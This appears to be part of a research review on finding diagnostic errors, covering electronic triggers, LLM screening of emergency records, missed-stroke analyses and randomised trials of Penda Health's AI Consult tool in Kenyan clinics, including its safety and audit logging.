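Reading flagged records is slow, and most recent work tries to reduce how much of it is needed. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce reviewers' judgements. One trigger flagged veterans who were sent home from an emergency department with dizziness, then admitted to hospital within 30 days for a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Reviewers found a missed opportunity in 39 of 82 such records. The best model selected 39 records, of which 36 contained a missed opportunity, raising the share from 48% to 92%. For a trigger based on abdominal pain, the share rose from 30% to 93%.

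Those figures are probably too high, since they include the records the researchers trained the models on. The models also used data from the later hospital stay, so they could help a hospital count its errors but could not have warned a doctor about to send a dizzy patient home.

LLMs can read both the notes and the coded data. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs the records of 288 emergency patients from nine American hospitals. The patients had either gone home and come back to be admitted within 72 hours, or gone to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within a day. Doctors found 39 missed opportunities for diagnosis.

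Claude Sonnet 4 found 28 of the 39 errors but also flagged 103 of the 249 visits without an error. GPT-5 mini found only 10 errors and wrongly flagged 31 visits. Yet GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with the individual doctors, scoring 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed least, at 0.31. Errors are uncommon even among flagged records, so a model that rarely reports one will usually agree with the reviewer. A model that flagged nothing would have classified 86% of these visits correctly but found none of the errors. A hospital choosing a model should therefore check how many known errors it finds.

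Marks and colleagues recommend using LLMs to decide which records a doctor reads first. Ranking the records by the models' estimated probability of an error would have cut the doctors' reading time from 24 hours to about 12 while still finding at least 80% of the errors. They chose the best model and cut-off for each group using the same cases on which they measured the savings, so a hospital should expect to save somewhat less time. It could also miss up to seven of the 39 errors, in addition to all those that the original trigger never flagged.

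### Working backwards from a stroke

Researchers can also start from the serious disease and look back for visits at which doctors might have caught it. This is one form of symptom-disease pair analysis of diagnostic error (SPADE), which pairs a disease with a symptom that doctors often attribute to something harmless, such as stroke with dizziness. *Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke* explains that a stroke at the back of the brain may cause dizziness without a weak arm or slurred speech, and so resemble an inner ear disorder.

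Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, identified adults admitted for stroke in nine US states and searched for emergency visits in the previous 30 days that had ended with the patient going home. They counted a stroke as a probable missed diagnosis if the earlier visit's diagnosis was benign headache or dizziness. About 1% of the stroke admissions met that definition. A looser definition, which also included other diagnoses unrelated to the brain's blood vessels, raised the figure to about 13%.

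Some people have an unrelated dizzy spell shortly before a stroke. Timing helps separate these from the missed strokes. If 50 patients went home with a diagnosis of dizziness in the month before their strokes, but only five did in a typical month the year before, then about 45 of the 50 visits were probably related to the stroke.

Even then, the doctor may have had no way of knowing. The veterans' records had this pattern of dizziness followed by stroke, and reviewers found a missed opportunity in fewer than half of them. SPADE usually relies on billing data, which lack the examination findings needed to tell whether the doctor could have made the diagnosis earlier. But billing data can cover very large numbers of people. *Factors Associated With Potentially Missed Diagnosis of Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* used claims from an insurer with more than 75 million members, which would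 still include a patient who gave up on one hospital and went to another.

### Checking the diagnosis before the patient leaves

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an LLM to look for errors during the visit. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The software, AI Consult, runs in the background and sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Only a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

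*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics where Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians access to the alerts. Doctors who did not know about the software rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%), or about one fewer in every 18 visits. This implies errors in roughly 29% of visits with the software, compared with 35% without it.

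In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and the reduction in diagnostic errors was small enough to be due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians for whom the software ran without showing its alerts.

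There are two reasons to be cautious about the 16%. The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the diagnoses. Two raters given the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained a diagnostic error. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

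OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, selected the raters and employed several of the authors. The later Kenyan trial, which as mentioned earlier showed that better diagnoses don't always make patients healthier, had more independent backing. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but Penda staff were again among the trial's authors.

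That trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of patients in the other group. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm.

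Experts rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, but patients did not clearly benefit, perhaps because many illnesses seen in primary care clear up whatever diagnosis or treatment the doctor records. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Fourteen days is also too short to show whether a clinic finds cancers sooner.

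An average can hide a large benefit to one patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

### When no alert looks like approval

AI Consult comments on a diagnosis only after the clinician has entered one. Because the clinician has already formed an opinion, they should be less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (a commission error) than if the software had proposed a diagnosis first. Omission errors become the greater worry, because the clinician may take the absence of an alert to mean that the diagnosis is right, much as the British breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

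At Penda, a green tick, which meant the software had raised no alert, was only mildly reassuring. The raters found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the software's last comment on the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. Penda's safety reports include three cases in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative: a child's misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection.

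How far clinicians can trust a checker's approval also depends on the kind of error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in clinical actions and tested whether LLMs could find them. In one set-up, the models' discrimination scores were between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong doses, units, codes and patient identifiers, but only 0.45 to 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. A delayed diagnosis often begins with a missing step, such as a scan that nobody ordered. Clinicians therefore have more reason to trust such a checker about a dose than about whether they have done enough tests.

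A blank screen can also mean that the check has not happened. Penda's early design showed nothing when GPT-4o found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The green tick solved that problem. A list of what the software had examined would also show clinicians when the notes contained no heart examination or a blood result was still missing.

AI can also approve a mistake explicitly. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice when the clinician clicked a button. Reviewers judged its advice potentially harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). Clinicians acted on 58% of the potentially harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such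 as the LLM endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. This may explain the difference, because clinicians could follow such advice by continuing with their plan, whereas following good advice meant changing it.

Clinicians might also become careless if they expect software to catch their mistakes. Penda's figures show no sign of this over ten weeks. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts and hardly changed among the rest. Those who could see the alerts may have learned to make fewer mistakes, or to write notes that GPT-4o accepted.

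Clinicians who are ranked by unresolved alerts have a reason to follow even bad advice. In the randomised trial, an expert panel considered 42 of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. For now, though, ignoring good advice seems to be the larger problem. The panel rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and disregarded 23.2% altogether. The panel judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts to be unjustified.

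### Tracing an error back to the AI

During Penda's first study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet track acknowledgements and was not displaying red alerts reliably. This matters because a clinician who ignores a warning needs a different remedy from one who never received it.

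To trace such errors, a record needs to show what the AI advised, when the advice appeared and what the clinician did about it.

| What the record should hold | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| The clinician's diagnosis before any advice | Whether the AI changed the diagnosis or endorsed an existing one |
| The patient data, instructions and model version used | Whether the model lacked an important symptom or result |
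| The exact output, including a green tick or an error message | Whether the AI was wrong, missed the problem or failed to run |
| When the output appeared and whether the clinician opened it | Whether the clinician could have acted on it |
| What the clinician did next, with a short reason for rejecting a serious alert | Whether the clinician followed the advice |

Even a complete log is not enough to establish what caused a decision. Agweyu and colleagues had full transcripts for the earlier version of AI Consult, but a clinician who added a diagnosis after reading the advice might have been about to add it anyway. A comparison group of clinicians who don't see the advice helps. Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, recording its alerts without showing them to anyone. The records later showed that the software had raised several red alerts about a young adult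 with chest pain who died.

If clinicians record their own diagnosis first, a hospital can also check whether the AI tends to miss the same diseases they do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes such an audit and illustrates it with invented figures. Out of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases (9.5% × 7.5%), so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. The model might have caught as many as 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, but a review of its average accuracy would not reveal the 15 that neither caught.

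The audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the chance level. With these error rates, even a model whose errors were unrelated to the clinicians' would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few clinics could have experts review that many cases, so most would have to pool their records or accept a less certain answer.

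Diagnoses that clinicians copy from AI advice into the notes should keep a label showing their source, to limit diagnostic momentum. The labels would also let researchers use an electronic trigger to find patients who received an AI-suggested diagnosis and then had an unplanned admission, and compare them with similar patients whose doctors worked without AI. None of the trigger studies above did this.
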